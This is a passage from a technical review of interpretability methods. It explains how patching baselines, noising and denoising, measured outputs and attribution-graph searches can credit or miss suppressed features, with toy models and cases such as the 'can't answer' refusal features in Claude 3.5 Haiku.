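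A model's training can also give it a neutral input. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which was trained to fill in text in which a random share of the tokens had been replaced with a special mask token. The mask therefore represents "no information at this position", and because the model saw it in training, replacing a word with it doesn't create the unfamiliar input that zeros or random noise might.

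Whether a mask baseline can credit an inactive feature depends on why the feature is off. If a known name suppresses a "can't answer" feature that is on by default, masking the name should let the feature turn on. A feature that needs evidence from the prompt, such as one for the Louvre, would probably stay off because the mask supplies none. Crediting that feature would require a contrasting prompt about the Louvre.

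The mask baseline is available only for models trained with masks, and most language models predict the next token instead. Madsen and colleagues also built other interpretability constraints into Steerling-8B. They report that its average benchmark scores are within about 10% of the scores of similarly sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) conclude that no method of this kind is free of assumptions. Their survey classifies methods by five choices, including the reference ("Compared to what?") and the path from the reference to the input, and proposes a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. The survey leaves out mechanistic interpretability, but reporting these choices is useful there too. Readers need to know the baseline, the path and the number of steps before they can conclude anything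 from an inactive feature getting zero credit.

### What a benchmark can say about the choice

*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for methods that locate circuits, compared contrasting activations, averages and the constants of optimal ablation as baselines for EAP. One of its scores, the integrated circuit-model distance, measures how far a method's circuits are from a faithfulness of 1, averaged over many circuit sizes, so the best possible score is zero.

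*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* identifies EAP with contrasting activations and EAP-IG as MIB's two best attribution methods. It also lists scores for EAP with averages on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. These range from 0.04 to 0.28, so the same baseline can work well on one task and much less well on another.

These results favour contrasting activations, but the MIB benchmark evaluates every circuit by replacing whatever lies outside it with contrasting activations, which gives an advantage to methods that search with the same replacements. The results support using the same baseline for the search and the test, but they don't show that contrasting activations are best for every question. They also don't show that contrasting activations find suppressed features, because the benchmark's circuits consist of attention heads, MLP layers and their connections.

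### What each baseline costs

The table compares the baselines for a gradient method applied to sparse features.

| Baseline | Inactive features that can get credit | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | None | One forward run and one backward pass, with no second prompt |
| Average over a reference distribution | Those active somewhere in it, but rare ones get almost nothing | Many runs to compute the averages, which the experimenter can reuse |
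| Several sampled inputs | Those active on at least one sample | More runs for each sample, and many samples for rare features |
| Contrasting prompt | Those it turns on | One extra forward run, and the work of finding a suitable prompt |
| Generated counterfactual | Those it turns on | Training a generator and checking that its outputs are realistic |

Integrated gradients multiplies the gradient computation by the number of steps. Marks and colleagues' version needs more compute than EAP-IG because it handles each layer separately, so the amount also grows with the depth of the model.

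A zero baseline is reasonable for measuring what the active features contributed or the effect of removing them. An average is better for attention heads, whose outputs have no natural zero, and it can credit an inactive feature that is common in the reference distribution. To explain why the model gave one answer rather than a particular alternative, the experimenter needs a contrasting prompt that produces the alternative. They should then look for the suppressors with integrated gradients or real patches, because attribution patching could credit the "can't answer" feature but miss the known name that kept it off.

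## Choosing the direction, the path and the measured output

A suppressed feature can get credit when the contrasting prompt turns it on, but it may still get none. Its credit also depends on which of the two runs receives the patch, which later components can respond to the patch, and which part of the output the experimenter measures. Each of these choices can hide the suppressed feature, its suppressor, or both.

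### What noising and denoising test

Most patches so far have put contrasting activations into the clean run, which Heimersheim and Nanda call *noising*. If the patch breaks the model's behaviour, the clean activation was necessary for it. *Denoising* puts clean activations into the contrasting run. If the behaviour returns, the clean activation was sufficient to restore it. In denoising, a component's credit is the patched output minus the output of the unpatched contrasting run.

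A suppressed feature has an activation of zero in the clean run. Noising turns the feature on in that run to test whether its firing would break the behaviour, while denoising turns it off in the contrasting run to test whether that restores the behaviour.

Noising and denoising give the same credit in the toy model with one "can't answer" feature, R, and an answer score of A = 3 − 4R. Noising R lowers the score from 3 to −1, and denoising R raises it from −1 to 3, so R gets a credit of 4 either way.

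Heimersheim and Nanda warn that the directions often disagree and explain why with two small circuits. In each, components X and Y feed into Z, and only Z connects to the output.

- In an AND gate, Z needs both X and Y. Noising either one breaks the behaviour, so noising finds both. Denoising X alone does nothing, because Y still has its contrasting value, and denoising Y alone fails for the same reason.
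- In an OR gate, Z needs only one of them. Noising X alone does nothing, because Y keeps Z on. Denoising either one restores the behaviour, so denoising finds both.

### Redundant suppressed features and redundant suppressors

Suppose the model has two "can't answer" features, R1 and R2, and answers only if both are off, so A = 3 − 4 max(R1, R2). This is an AND gate on the two features being off. Both are off on the clean prompt, where A = 3, and both are on for the contrasting prompt, where A = −1. Noising R1 gives A = 3 − 4 max(1, 0) = −1, a credit of 4, and noising R2 does the same. Denoising R1 gives A = 3 − 4 max(0, 1) = −1, a credit of 0, because R2 still blocks the answer.

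Two suppressors of one feature form an OR gate. In the earlier example of a known name (K) and a document (D), R = ReLU(1 − 2K − 2D), and noising either suppressor alone had no effect. Denoising either one changes it from 0 to 1 in the contrasting run, which turns R off and raises A from −1 to 3, so each gets a credit of 4.

The table adds two other ways R1 and R2 can combine. In every row, A is 3 on the clean prompt and −1 on the contrasting one.

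| How the network works | Component patched alone | Noising credit | Denoising credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either suppressed feature can block: A = 3 − 4 max(R1, R2) | R1 or R2 | 4 | 0 |
| Blocking takes both features: A = 3 − 4 min(R1, R2) | R1 or R2 | 0 | 4 |
| The features' effects add up: A = 3 − 2R1 − 2R2 | R1 or R2 | 2 | 2 |
| Either suppressor keeps R off: R = ReLU(1 − 2K − 2D), A = 3 − 4R | K or D | 0 | 4 |

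Most methods for finding circuits use noising. In a network like the last one, noising alone would find R, with a credit of 4, but would miss both of the suppressors that kept it off. Denoising finds both suppressors, but only if the contrasting prompt removes both. Otherwise, R stays off in both runs.

### Running both directions

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, propose searching for a circuit in both directions, noising and denoising, and sorting its connections by which search finds them. They class a connection found only by noising as part of an AND gate, and one found only by denoising as part of an OR gate. If both searches find a connection, its effect adds to those of the other connections.

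Chen and colleagues also explain why some noising searches find one member of an OR gate at random. A greedy algorithm such as ACDC leaves an unimportant connection patched while it tests the next one. If it tests K first, nothing changes, so it discards K and leaves it at 0. Noising D then turns R on, so the algorithm keeps D. If it tests D first, it keeps K instead. A gradient estimate in the clean run misses both suppressors, just as it missed K when K was the only one.

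In tests on three tasks in GPT-2 small, removing a circuit found with both noising and denoising damaged the model's performance more than removing a circuit of the same size found with noising alone, so the combined search had found more of the relevant connections. Circuits from the combined search also varied less between runs. But the two kinds of circuit were about equally faithful, because a circuit needs only one member of each OR gate to reproduce the model's behaviour. A circuit can therefore score high on faithfulness even if it is missing the second suppressor.

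The sorting depends on how many connections each search keeps. If the noising circuit is much larger, it will include additive connections that the denoising circuit leaves out, and the method will wrongly assign them to AND gates. Chen and colleagues therefore make the two circuits the same size. They also say that any circuit breaks down into AND, OR and additive gates. But none of these gates turns an "on" into an "off", as a suppressor does. Suppression fits their scheme only if the experimenter treats the "off" state of a feature as the gate's input, as in the two-feature example above.

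An experimenter can also measure how far the directions disagree. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, prove that a component's noising credit equals its denoising credit plus an *interaction*, which measures how much the component's effect depends on the rest of the model:

interaction = clean output − denoised output − noised output + contrasting output.

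For R1 in the first row of the table, the interaction is 3 − (−1) − (−1) + (−1) = 4. For K in the last row, it is 3 − 3 − 3 + (−1) = −4. In these examples, redundant blockers have a positive interaction and redundant suppressors have a negative one. The sign alone doesn't identify the mechanism, because two features that can block only together also have an interaction of −4.

Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured interactions in GPT-2 small on 1,000 pairs of prompts for the indirect object task, where the contrasting prompt in each pair had three different names. One of the heads that copy the correct name into the answer got a credit of 2.575 from denoising, the highest of all 144 heads, but only 0.294 from noising. Noising ranked nine heads that help detect the repeated name among its top 26, but denoising ranked only one of the nine that high.

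The disagreement was much smaller when the prompts were similar. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.996 on subject-verb agreement, where the contrast changes one word from singular to plural. The correlation was 0.509 on the indirect object task with three new names, and it fell to 0.15 in the larger GPT-2 medium. For smooth functions, Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove an upper bound on the interaction that shrinks as the clean and contrasting activations get closer. The directions may therefore disagree when an experimenter changes enough of the prompt to activate a suppressed feature.

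### Redundant causes and broken chains

Mueller argues that redundancy is a problem for any method that tests a cause by checking whether the effect would have happened without it. In an example from Hall, Suzy and Billy throw rocks that hit a bottle at the same time. Either rock alone would have broken the bottle, so testing one rock at a time identifies neither as a cause. The same problem arises when the experimenter noises K and D separately.

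If Suzy's rock breaks the bottle before Billy's can reach it, philosophers call this *preemption*. Mueller considers the backup heads in GPT-2 small an example, since they take over when the experimenter ablates the heads that normally copy the name. Preemption is easier to investigate than causes acting together, because the experimenter can remove a cause they have already found and see what takes over. When the causes act together, the experimenter may not find a first cause to remove.

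Mueller's second argument, illustrated earlier by the boulder and the hiker, is that dependence isn't always transitive. The two suppressors show this too. Let S = 1 − 2K − 2D be R's total input before the threshold. S depends on K, because noising K raises S from −3 on the clean prompt to −1. The answer score depends on S, because forcing S to 1 turns R on and lowers the score to −1. But the score doesn't depend on K, because noising K alone leaves S below zero and R off.

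Mueller makes several proposals, which need some adjustment for suppressed features.

Mueller recommends injecting inactive components, meaning forcing them to high values, and including a component if removing it weakens the behaviour or injecting it causes the behaviour. If the behaviour is answering the question, R fails both tests, because removing it changes nothing and injecting it prevents the answer. Experimenters should therefore also include components whose injection stops the behaviour, or treat refusal as the behaviour to explain.

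**Search over sets of components.** Some components, such as K and D, get credit from noising only when they are noised together. Testing every set is infeasible, so Mueller suggests a greedy search as a compromise. Testing only pairs is more manageable, since a hundred active features at one token form 4,950 pairs, but it would miss a third suppressor.

Using a feature's activation as the measured output can reveal links that don't change the final output by themselves. An earlier circuit for continuing numbered lists in Pythia-70M contained a feature for succession, but nothing in the circuit led to it. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the measured output and found a chain from features for individual numbers, through features for lists of numbers, to features for increasing sequences.

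The same change of measured output can find redundant suppressors if the experimenter measures R's total input, S, instead of its activation. R's activation stays at zero when the experimenter noises K, so measuring it is no better than measuring the answer score. But S rises from −3 to −1 when the experimenter noises either K or D, so single patches reveal both. The experimenter must already know about R to use this method.

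Mueller also recommends more diverse data, since two components with the same effect on one narrow set of prompts may have different effects elsewhere.

In 2024, Mueller acknowledged that nobody had yet shown simultaneous redundant causes in a large language model, and noted that the effects of components with similar roles often add. Chen and colleagues later reported OR gates in GPT-2 small, where removing one connection had little effect. But they had classed connections as OR gates partly because noising didn't detect them, which makes the result weaker than it sounds.

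### When patching and ablation disagree

Redundancy isn't the only reason why two experiments on the same component can disagree. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, compares patching a component with deleting its contribution by editing the model's weights. The theorem assumes that each component adds its contribution separately and that the measured output is a weighted sum of these contributions. Let β be the component's weight in that sum, r its activation in the run that receives the patch, and d its activation in the run that supplies it. Then

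- patching changes the output by β(d − r)
- ablation changes the output by −βr.

The effect of patching depends on how much a component's activation differs between the two runs, while the effect of ablation depends only on its activation in the receiving run. Neither effect limits the size of the other. For R, β = −4, r = 0 and d = 1, so patching changes the score by −4 and ablation changes it by 0. If a component is equally active on both prompts, ablation changes the score and patching doesn't.

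Khemais also constructs a case with active components. A model chooses between two answers by the sign of its output, which starts at −1. Each of several components has β = 1, r = −0.5 and d = 1. Patching any one of them adds 1.5, which moves the output to 0.5 and reverses the answer, but ablating any one adds only 0.5, which leaves the output at −0.5 and the answer unchanged. An experimenter who relied on ablation might conclude that none of the components matters.

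If the output is a sum, the proof is simple arithmetic. The supporting experiments use small transformers trained on artificial tasks. A sum rules out the kind of redundancy shown in the first two rows of the table, which depends on a maximum or a minimum. In a purely additive model, noising and denoising give the same credit, so the disagreement here comes entirely from the baseline.

### Following the path through an inactive feature

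Patching K shows that the known name matters, but not how its effect reaches the answer. *Path patching* changes a component's effect on one chosen later component and leaves its other effects alone. In the toy model with a single suppressor, where R = ReLU(1 − 2K), the experimenter can test the path from K through R to the answer score as follows:

1. Run both prompts and save the activations. K is 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the contrasting one.
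2. Recompute R with the contrasting value of K and clean values for everything else. This gives R = 1.
3. Run the clean prompt again with R set to 1 and K left at 1. The score falls from 3 to −1, so the path gets a credit of 4.

K's direct path to the score gets no credit, as in the earlier calculation that held R at zero. K does affect the score, but only through R, and holding R at zero blocks that path.

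An experimenter could easily make this mistake by listing only the features that are active on the clean prompt and freezing everything else. R wouldn't be on the list, so every tested path from K would get zero credit. An attribution graph that leaves out inactive features has a similar gap. Comparing the path credits with K's total credit from an ordinary patch, which lets all later components respond, can reveal the omission. If the total is 4 and every listed path gets 0, the list is missing something.

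Heimersheim and Nanda use path patching to distinguish *mediation*, in which one component affects the output through another, from a direct effect that the second component only amplifies or reduces. Path patching also separates the two hypothetical networks that zero ablation of single components couldn't tell apart. In the second network, A = 4K − 1 and R has no outgoing connections, so the direct path gets a credit of 4 and the path through R gets 0. In the toy model, the direct path gets 0 and the path through R gets 4.

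Redundancy affects paths as well as components. If both K and D suppress R, noising the path from K to R leaves R off, so the experimenter has to change both paths together to turn R on. If K alone suppresses both R1 and R2, and either can block the answer, noising gives each path a credit of 4. These credits add up to 8, although K's total effect is 4. Denoising gives each path a credit of 0.

Denoising R alone also restores the full score in the single-suppressor model, even though K stays at its contrasting value. Heimersheim and Nanda explain that a component's clean activation already reflects the clean values of everything before it. R's clean value of zero includes the effect of the known name, so restoring it makes restoring K unnecessary. This result shows that the effect passes through R, but it doesn't show that K is irrelevant.

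### How the measured output can hide suppression

In the toy model, the answer score directly compares answering with refusing. In a real model, the experimenter has to choose which logits to compare, and a common choice can hide R completely.

Suppose the clean prompt is "Who painted *Guernica*?" and the model has only three possible next tokens. "Picasso" has a logit of 10, "Dalí" has 6, and a word that begins a refusal has 7. Forcing R on lowers the logits of both names by 4 and leaves the refusal word's logit unchanged. The table shows the effect on several measures.

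| Measured output | R off | R on | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "Picasso" minus logit of "Dalí" | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Logit of "Picasso" minus logit of the refusal word | 3 | −1 | −4 |
| Logit of "Picasso" | 10 | 6 | −4 |
| Probability of "Picasso" | 94% | 27% | −67 points |
| Log probability of "Picasso" | −0.07 | −1.32 | −1.25 |
| KL divergence from the clean prediction | 0 | 1.07 | +1.07 |

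Forcing R on makes the model refuse instead of answer, but the difference between the two names stays at 4. R therefore gets no credit on the first measure, even though its baseline is non-zero.

Heimersheim and Nanda have good reasons to trust the logit difference most. Components add their outputs to the residual stream, and the logit difference is a mostly linear function of that stream, so a component's contribution is roughly the same size regardless of what the other components add. This isn't true of probability. They point out that adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

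Probability can also hide an inactive feature. If "Picasso" started 10 points above the refusal word instead of 3, and these were the only two options, turning R on would lower the probability of "Picasso" only from 99.995% to 99.75%, although the logit difference would still fall by 4. In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda found that probability can also miss components that work against the correct answer. When they swapped the names, probability detected one of the two heads known to do this in GPT-2 small, while the logit difference detected both.

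The logit difference between "Mary" and "John" misses R because it removes any effect shared by both names, including the effect of the components that make the model produce a name at all. Researchers like this property because it helps them find out how the model chooses between names. To explain why the model gave a name instead of refusing, they need to measure the logit of the name minus the logit of a refusal word.

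The experimenter should choose this second token as they chose the contrasting prompt, by first deciding what the model might have done instead. Running the contrasting prompt and seeing how the model's answer begins can help. If refusals can begin with several words, comparing the name with only one of them may miss part of the effect, so the experimenter can add up the probabilities of all of them and use the logarithm of the ratio between the name's probability and that sum.

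Some situations call for another measure alongside the logit difference:

- If the experimenter doesn't know what an inactive feature would do, KL divergence can show whether turning it on changes the predictions at all. It gives no direction, and it also picks up changes that have nothing to do with the question.
- If a patch seems to restore the answer, the individual logits can show whether it has merely damaged the model. In the *Guernica* example with R on, "Picasso" is 1 point below the refusal word. A patch that made all the logits equal would raise the difference from −1 to 0, which looks like a quarter of the 4-point recovery, although the model would then know nothing.
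- If two suppressors may be keeping the feature off, its total input before the threshold can reveal each of them.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend calculating several measures for every patch, because this takes little compute compared with running the model. When the measures disagree about an inactive feature, the disagreement can help identify the feature's role. R has no effect on the difference between two names and a large effect on the difference between a name and a refusal word, so it influences whether the model answers but not which name it gives.

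## Finding candidate inactive features for an attribution graph

An experimenter must find a suppressed feature before patching it. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, but only 235 of them are active on an average token. An attribution graph sorts through the active features automatically but leaves out the others. Researchers have found suppressed features mainly by comparing two prompts, and more automatic searches are still mostly proposals.

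### How researchers build the graph

Ameisen and colleagues use *cross-layer transcoders*, whose features each read the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. They build the graph for a prompt as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt. Save its attention patterns, which set how much each token takes from each earlier token, and the factors by which it rescales the residual stream.
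2. Replace the MLP layers with the transcoder, add back the transcoder's errors, and hold the attention patterns and rescaling factors at their saved values.
3. Choose a target, which can be an output logit or an active feature. A backward pass from the target gives the weights that connect all the earlier nodes to it, and so the strengths of its incoming edges.
4. Repeat for the other active features, or for the most influential ones if the prompt is long.
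5. Prune the graph.

Fixing the attention patterns makes the edges linear, because the only nonlinear step left is each feature's own threshold. A feature's input before the threshold is then the sum of its incoming edges. However, the graph can't show why an attention head attended to one token rather than another.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so pruning is essential. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and rescale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence is the total strength of all its paths to the output. If the matrix P contains the rescaled edges, the sum over paths of every length is

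P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I.

The default settings keep the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and about one edge in 500.

### Why a successful suppressor drops out

Pruning uses absolute values, so a strong negative edge counts as much as a strong positive one. A suppressor that halves another feature's activation can therefore appear in the graph, but one that turns the feature off completely may not.

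In the toy model, the known name K turns off the "can't answer" feature R, so the experimenter never uses R as a target and never calculates the negative edge from K. K then has no path to the answer score, so its influence is zero and pruning removes it.

If the experimenter adds R to the graph by hand, a backward pass from R gives edges of 1 from the constant and −2 from K, which show that K keeps R off. But R's edge to the answer score is still zero, so K still has no path to the output. The experimenter also has to exempt R from pruning and measure its effect on the output separately, for example by forcing R to 1.

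### The known-entity circuit

The "can't answer" features of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the inspiration for R, are the best-known example of suppressed features. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found them while studying why the model sometimes makes up facts (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Given the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", the model guesses "Pickleball". When a user asks it in a chat which sport Batkin plays, it apologises and says it can't find a record of him.

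In the attribution graph for the start of the apology, features related to sport push the model to name a sport, but a stronger competing path runs through the "can't answer" features. These are active in texts where an assistant questions a user's premise or says it has too little information. Features that fire on chat prompts in general activate the "can't answer" features, which suggests that the "can't answer" features are on by default. A group of "unknown name" features, which also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, activates them further.

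Lindsey and colleagues then asked the same question about Michael Jordan and built a graph that focused on the "can't answer" features. All of these were off or weaker than on the Batkin prompt. Features for known entities and known answers inhibited them, and features for Michael Jordan activated those inhibitors.

The same features helped explain a mistake. Claude 3.5 Haiku credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper on image recognition that he didn't write, but it declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, a lesser-known researcher. Several of the "known answer" and "known entity" features were weakly active for Karpathy. The model may have recognised his name and suppressed the refusal without recalling any of his papers.

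The table lists the interventions that Lindsey and colleagues report.

| Question | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Batkin's sport | Activate the "known answer" and "known entity" features | The model names a seemingly random sport, in one case chess |
| Jordan's sport | Inhibit the "known answer" features | The model sometimes gives an uncertain reply such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" |
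| Jordan's sport | Activate the "unknown name" features | The model doesn't refuse |
| A paper by Batson | Activate the "known answer" features | The "can't answer" features weaken and the model makes up a paper |
| A paper by Karpathy | Strongly inhibit the "known answer" and "known entity" features | The "can't answer" features strengthen and the model eventually refuses |

Most of these results fit the proposed circuit, in which recognising a name suppresses a default refusal. The third result doesn't, because the "unknown name" features should have helped turn the refusal on. Lindsey and colleagues also had to use interventions much stronger than the features' activations on the original prompts, and they concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

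Their technique fixes the outputs of the MLP layers up to a chosen layer, so within that range the direct effects on other features have to match the graph. The changes in the model's answers are therefore better evidence than the changes in the "can't answer" features.

The example also includes "can't answer" features that were only partly suppressed on the Jordan prompt. These were still active, so an ordinary graph could include them. Only the features that were completely off required a special search.

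### Comparing the features on two prompts

The search that found these features used pairs of prompts, one with a known name and one with an unknown name. Ameisen and colleagues describe it as focusing on the features that were active on at least one prompt of each pair. To apply it to a new case, an experimenter can:

1. From the features active on either prompt, pick out those that are off on the clean one.
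2. Use each of these as a target on the clean prompt, which takes one backward pass per feature and token.
3. Add up the positive and negative edges into each target separately.
4. Force the most promising features on to see whether they change the output.

The third step helps distinguish suppressed features from those that would be inactive even without suppression. R's positive edges add up to 1, so R would exceed its threshold of zero if K were absent. A feature for tennis would probably get little positive input from the question about Jordan, so removing its negative edges wouldn't turn it on.

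A pair requires only one extra run of the model. Working out what the candidates respond to is slower, and people still largely do it by reading examples of text that activate them.

### Adding a suspected feature by hand

An experimenter who already suspects that a feature matters can skip the second prompt and use it directly as a target. This takes one backward pass for each token of interest. Ameisen and colleagues note that this approach gives up one of the main benefits of attribution graphs, the ability to explore a model without a hypothesis.

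Earlier work on the same model can suggest which inactive features to look for. Lindsey and colleagues, for example, looked for the "known answer" features from the Jordan prompt when they studied the questions about Karpathy and Batson. Their graph for the Jordan prompt also combined the two searches, because they used the contrast with Batkin to choose which features to focus on.

### Features that are one ablation away from firing

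Ameisen and colleagues suggest ablating active features and looking for inactive ones that become active as a result. This approach needs neither a contrasting prompt nor a prior guess about which inactive feature matters, but they report no test of it.

The linear edges show when a single ablation should be enough. Let h be the inactive feature's total input on the clean prompt, θ its threshold, and e the negative edge from an active suppressor. Removing that edge raises the input to h − e, so the feature comes on if

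h ≤ θ < h − e.

For R, h = −1, θ = 0 and e = −2. Removing K raises R's input from −1 to 1, which is above the threshold, so ablating K alone makes R fire. If a document also suppresses R, no single ablation turns R on, and the search misses it.

On a 20-token prompt with 235 active features per token, ablating each feature separately would take 4,700 runs. After each run, the experimenter would have to check the output and the inactive features at every later token. Ablating every pair of features would take about 11 million runs. Calculating the edges directly would avoid the extra runs but would miss suppressors that act through other features.

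The search could also return many features that don't matter. A feature just below its threshold might come on after almost any disturbance without affecting the answer. Others might come on because the model is compensating for the damage, as in the Hydra effect. So the experimenter would still have to force each candidate on in the original run and measure the output.

### Searching for negative weights

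A strong negative weight between two features could reveal suppression without any particular prompt. Ameisen and colleagues define the *virtual weight* V from a source feature s to a later target t as the inner product of the direction that t reads and the sum of what s writes to the layers between them. An experimenter could start from a feature that blocks the answer and list the sources with the most negative weights into it.

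Most of the candidates on the list might be meaningless, because millions of features share the residual stream and two features can have a large weight between them even if they never fire on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues call this *interference*. They examined the connections of 1,000 features over about 150 million tokens and found that many of the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together.

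Their main remedy is to multiply each weight by a measure of how often, and how strongly, the two features fire together:

adjusted weight = V × E[a_s a_t] / E[a_t],

where a_s and a_t are the features' activations and E is an average over many tokens. This makes the connections of many features easier to interpret. But if s always turns t off, a_s a_t is zero on every token, so the adjusted weight is zero however negative V is.

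For example, suppose K is 1 on 80% of prompts and 0 on the rest. With a weight of −2, R = ReLU(1 − 2K) is active only when K is 0, so the adjusted weight is zero and the filter removes K, even though K turns R off completely. With a weight of −0.5, R falls only to 0.5 when K is 1, so the adjusted weight is −0.5 × 0.4/0.6, or about −0.33, and the filter keeps K.

Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that filtering by co-occurrence will miss important inhibitory weights. If two features connected by a strong negative weight never fire together, the weight could be interference, or one feature could be perfectly suppressing the other. Co-occurrence statistics alone don't distinguish these cases.

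Another filter that Ameisen and colleagues used may work better for finding suppressed features. To study addition, they kept only features that were active on at least 10 of 10,000 addition prompts, and found that most of the remaining connections were interpretable. This filter requires both features in a connection to be active somewhere in the domain, but they don't have to be active at the same time. On a set of questions about known and unknown people, it could keep both the "known answer" features and the "can't answer" features they suppress. Ameisen and colleagues did not use it to look for suppressed features.

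Virtual weights also leave out effects that attention heads carry between tokens. If a feature active at a person's name suppresses one that would otherwise fire at the end of the prompt, the virtual weight between them doesn't include that suppression.

The table compares the four searches.

| Search | Main cost | What it can miss | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Features active on either prompt of a pair | One extra run, then a backward pass for each candidate | Features that are off on both prompts | Found the "can't answer" features |
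| A suspected feature added by hand | One backward pass per token | Features nobody suspects | Used on the Jordan prompt, with candidates from a pair |
| One ablation away | Thousands of runs, even for a short prompt | Features with redundant suppressors | Only proposed |
| Negative virtual weights | Activation statistics over a large set of texts | Perfect suppression, if the filter uses co-occurrence; effects carried by attention | Tested on addition, but not as a search for suppressed features |

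### A suppressor in an image generator

Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) later applied attribution graphs to an image model in *DifFRACT*. They trained transcoders on FLUX.1 schnell, which turns a text prompt into an image by removing noise in four steps. Each graph explains the input to one chosen feature before its threshold is applied, so it shows which active features pushed that target up or down even when the target is inactive. The researcher has to choose the target in advance, and the graph can't include another inactive feature between a source and the target because sources must be active.

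In the graph of a feature for cats, Mazur and colleagues found a text feature that responds to the word "dog" and has many negative outgoing edges. They suspected this feature keeps cats out of pictures of dogs. To test this, they multiplied features' activations by negative numbers, which reverses the features' effects, and generated 36 images for each intervention. Annotators labelled the images without knowing which intervention had produced them.

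| Prompt | Intervention | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | Cat features × −60 | The cat disappears from 88.9% of images |
| Dog | Suppressor × −60 | No image shows a cat |
| Dog | Dog features × −60 | The dog disappears from 29 of 36 images, and a cat appears in one |
| Dog | Dog features × −20 and suppressor × −30 | The dog becomes a cat in 36.1% of images |

Changing the suppressor seems to matter only when the dog features also change. Mazur and colleagues caution that the last intervention adds the suppressor but also uses a different strength from the one before it, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the suppressor's effect.

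The negative multipliers also make the result harder to interpret. Multiplying the suppressor by −30 replaces its negative effect on the cat features with a positive one 30 times as large. The cats may have appeared because of this push rather than because the cat features would have come on without suppression. Setting the suppressor to zero would test more directly whether removing the suppression is enough.

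Each attribution graph uses up to 1,000 backward passes, which take about 40 minutes on one high-end GPU. Mazur and colleagues inspected roughly 2,000 features and built about 150 graphs to find their case studies.

### Changing the model instead of the prompt

A contrast can also come from changing the model's weights. In *Circuit-Diff*, Friedman and Song (2026) edited Gemma-2-2B, a small language model, to place the Eiffel Tower in Rome instead of Paris. They built one attribution graph before the edit and one after, using the same prompt and transcoder. Features that were off before the edit and on after it are candidates for promoting "Rome", and those that disappeared are candidates for promoting "Paris".

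Circuit-Diff can therefore find a feature that is off in the original model, but without a further filter it finds far too many. Across 500 edits, newly active features made up 94.4% of the nodes in an average-sized graph. To filter them, Friedman and Song measured how much activations changed on prompts about related facts that the edit shouldn't affect, and kept only features whose activations changed by more than the 99th percentile of these changes. This left 14% of the nodes on the side that gained activation.

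To test the candidates, they activated the highest-ranked 5% in the unedited model, without the filter. This raised the new answer's logit, measured relative to the average logit, by 9.98. Activating the same number of features chosen by their influence in the graph raised it by 5.90. This is good evidence that some inactive features would have promoted the new answer if active, but it doesn't show that anything was suppressing them, because the edit may have given them new positive input.

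The edit also makes the transcoder less accurate on the edited fact, because it was trained to imitate the original model. A measure of how much of the graph runs through features instead of errors fell by about 0.3 on these prompts, so some of the apparent changes may be artefacts. An edit that replaces one city with another probably wouldn't reveal a "can't answer" feature, because the model answers confidently before and after the edit.

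### Features that attention keeps off

A feature can also be off because no attention head brought it the information it needs. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extends attribution graphs to explain what heads attend to. A head's score for a pair of tokens is the product of two linear functions, one for each token's residual stream. If both streams are sums of features, the score expands into terms, most of which multiply a feature at one token by a feature at the other. Negative terms lower the score and make the head attend less between those two tokens.

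In one case, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. A feature for plausible properties was active only on the yellow prompt, and a feature for discordant statements only on the red one. Kamath and colleagues traced the difference to two sets of attention heads. Together, "banana" and "yellow" raised the scores of the heads that feed the plausible-properties feature and lowered the scores of those that feed the discordant-statements feature. "Banana" and "red" did the reverse. When the researchers weakened a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the heads' input, the answer changed from "Yes" to "No".

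Decomposing the attention score into products of features helps explain why the discordant-statements feature stays off on the yellow prompt, which an ordinary graph with fixed attention can't show. However, every feature in a non-zero term must be active, so the decomposition can reveal active features with negative effects but not inactive features. Kamath and colleagues needed the second prompt to know that the inactive feature was worth explaining. They also have no automatic way to pick out the important inhibitory terms. If a hundred features are active at each of two tokens, a single head's score has 10,000 products of features.

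### Which inactive features deserve a mention

Even a complete search would find too many candidates for a useful explanation. Forcing almost any feature on strongly enough, even one for penguins or French verbs, would probably change the answer about Michael Jordan. Philosophers face the same difficulty in explaining why unwatered plants died, since the Queen failed to water them just as the gardener did.

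Helen Beebee, in *Causing and Nothingness* (2004), responds by denying that omissions are causes. We blame the gardener because watering was his job, but in her view causation can't depend on whose job it was. She still allows omissions in explanations. An analyst who agreed could keep inactive features out of the attribution graph and mention the relevant ones in the accompanying text.

In *Causation by Omission* (2005), the philosopher Sarah McGrath accepts that some omissions are causes and uses a standard of normality to decide which. The gardener's failure to water the plants caused their death, but the Queen's did not, because only the gardener would normally have prevented it. On this account, inactive features can count as causes, but only if we can say what is normal for a feature.

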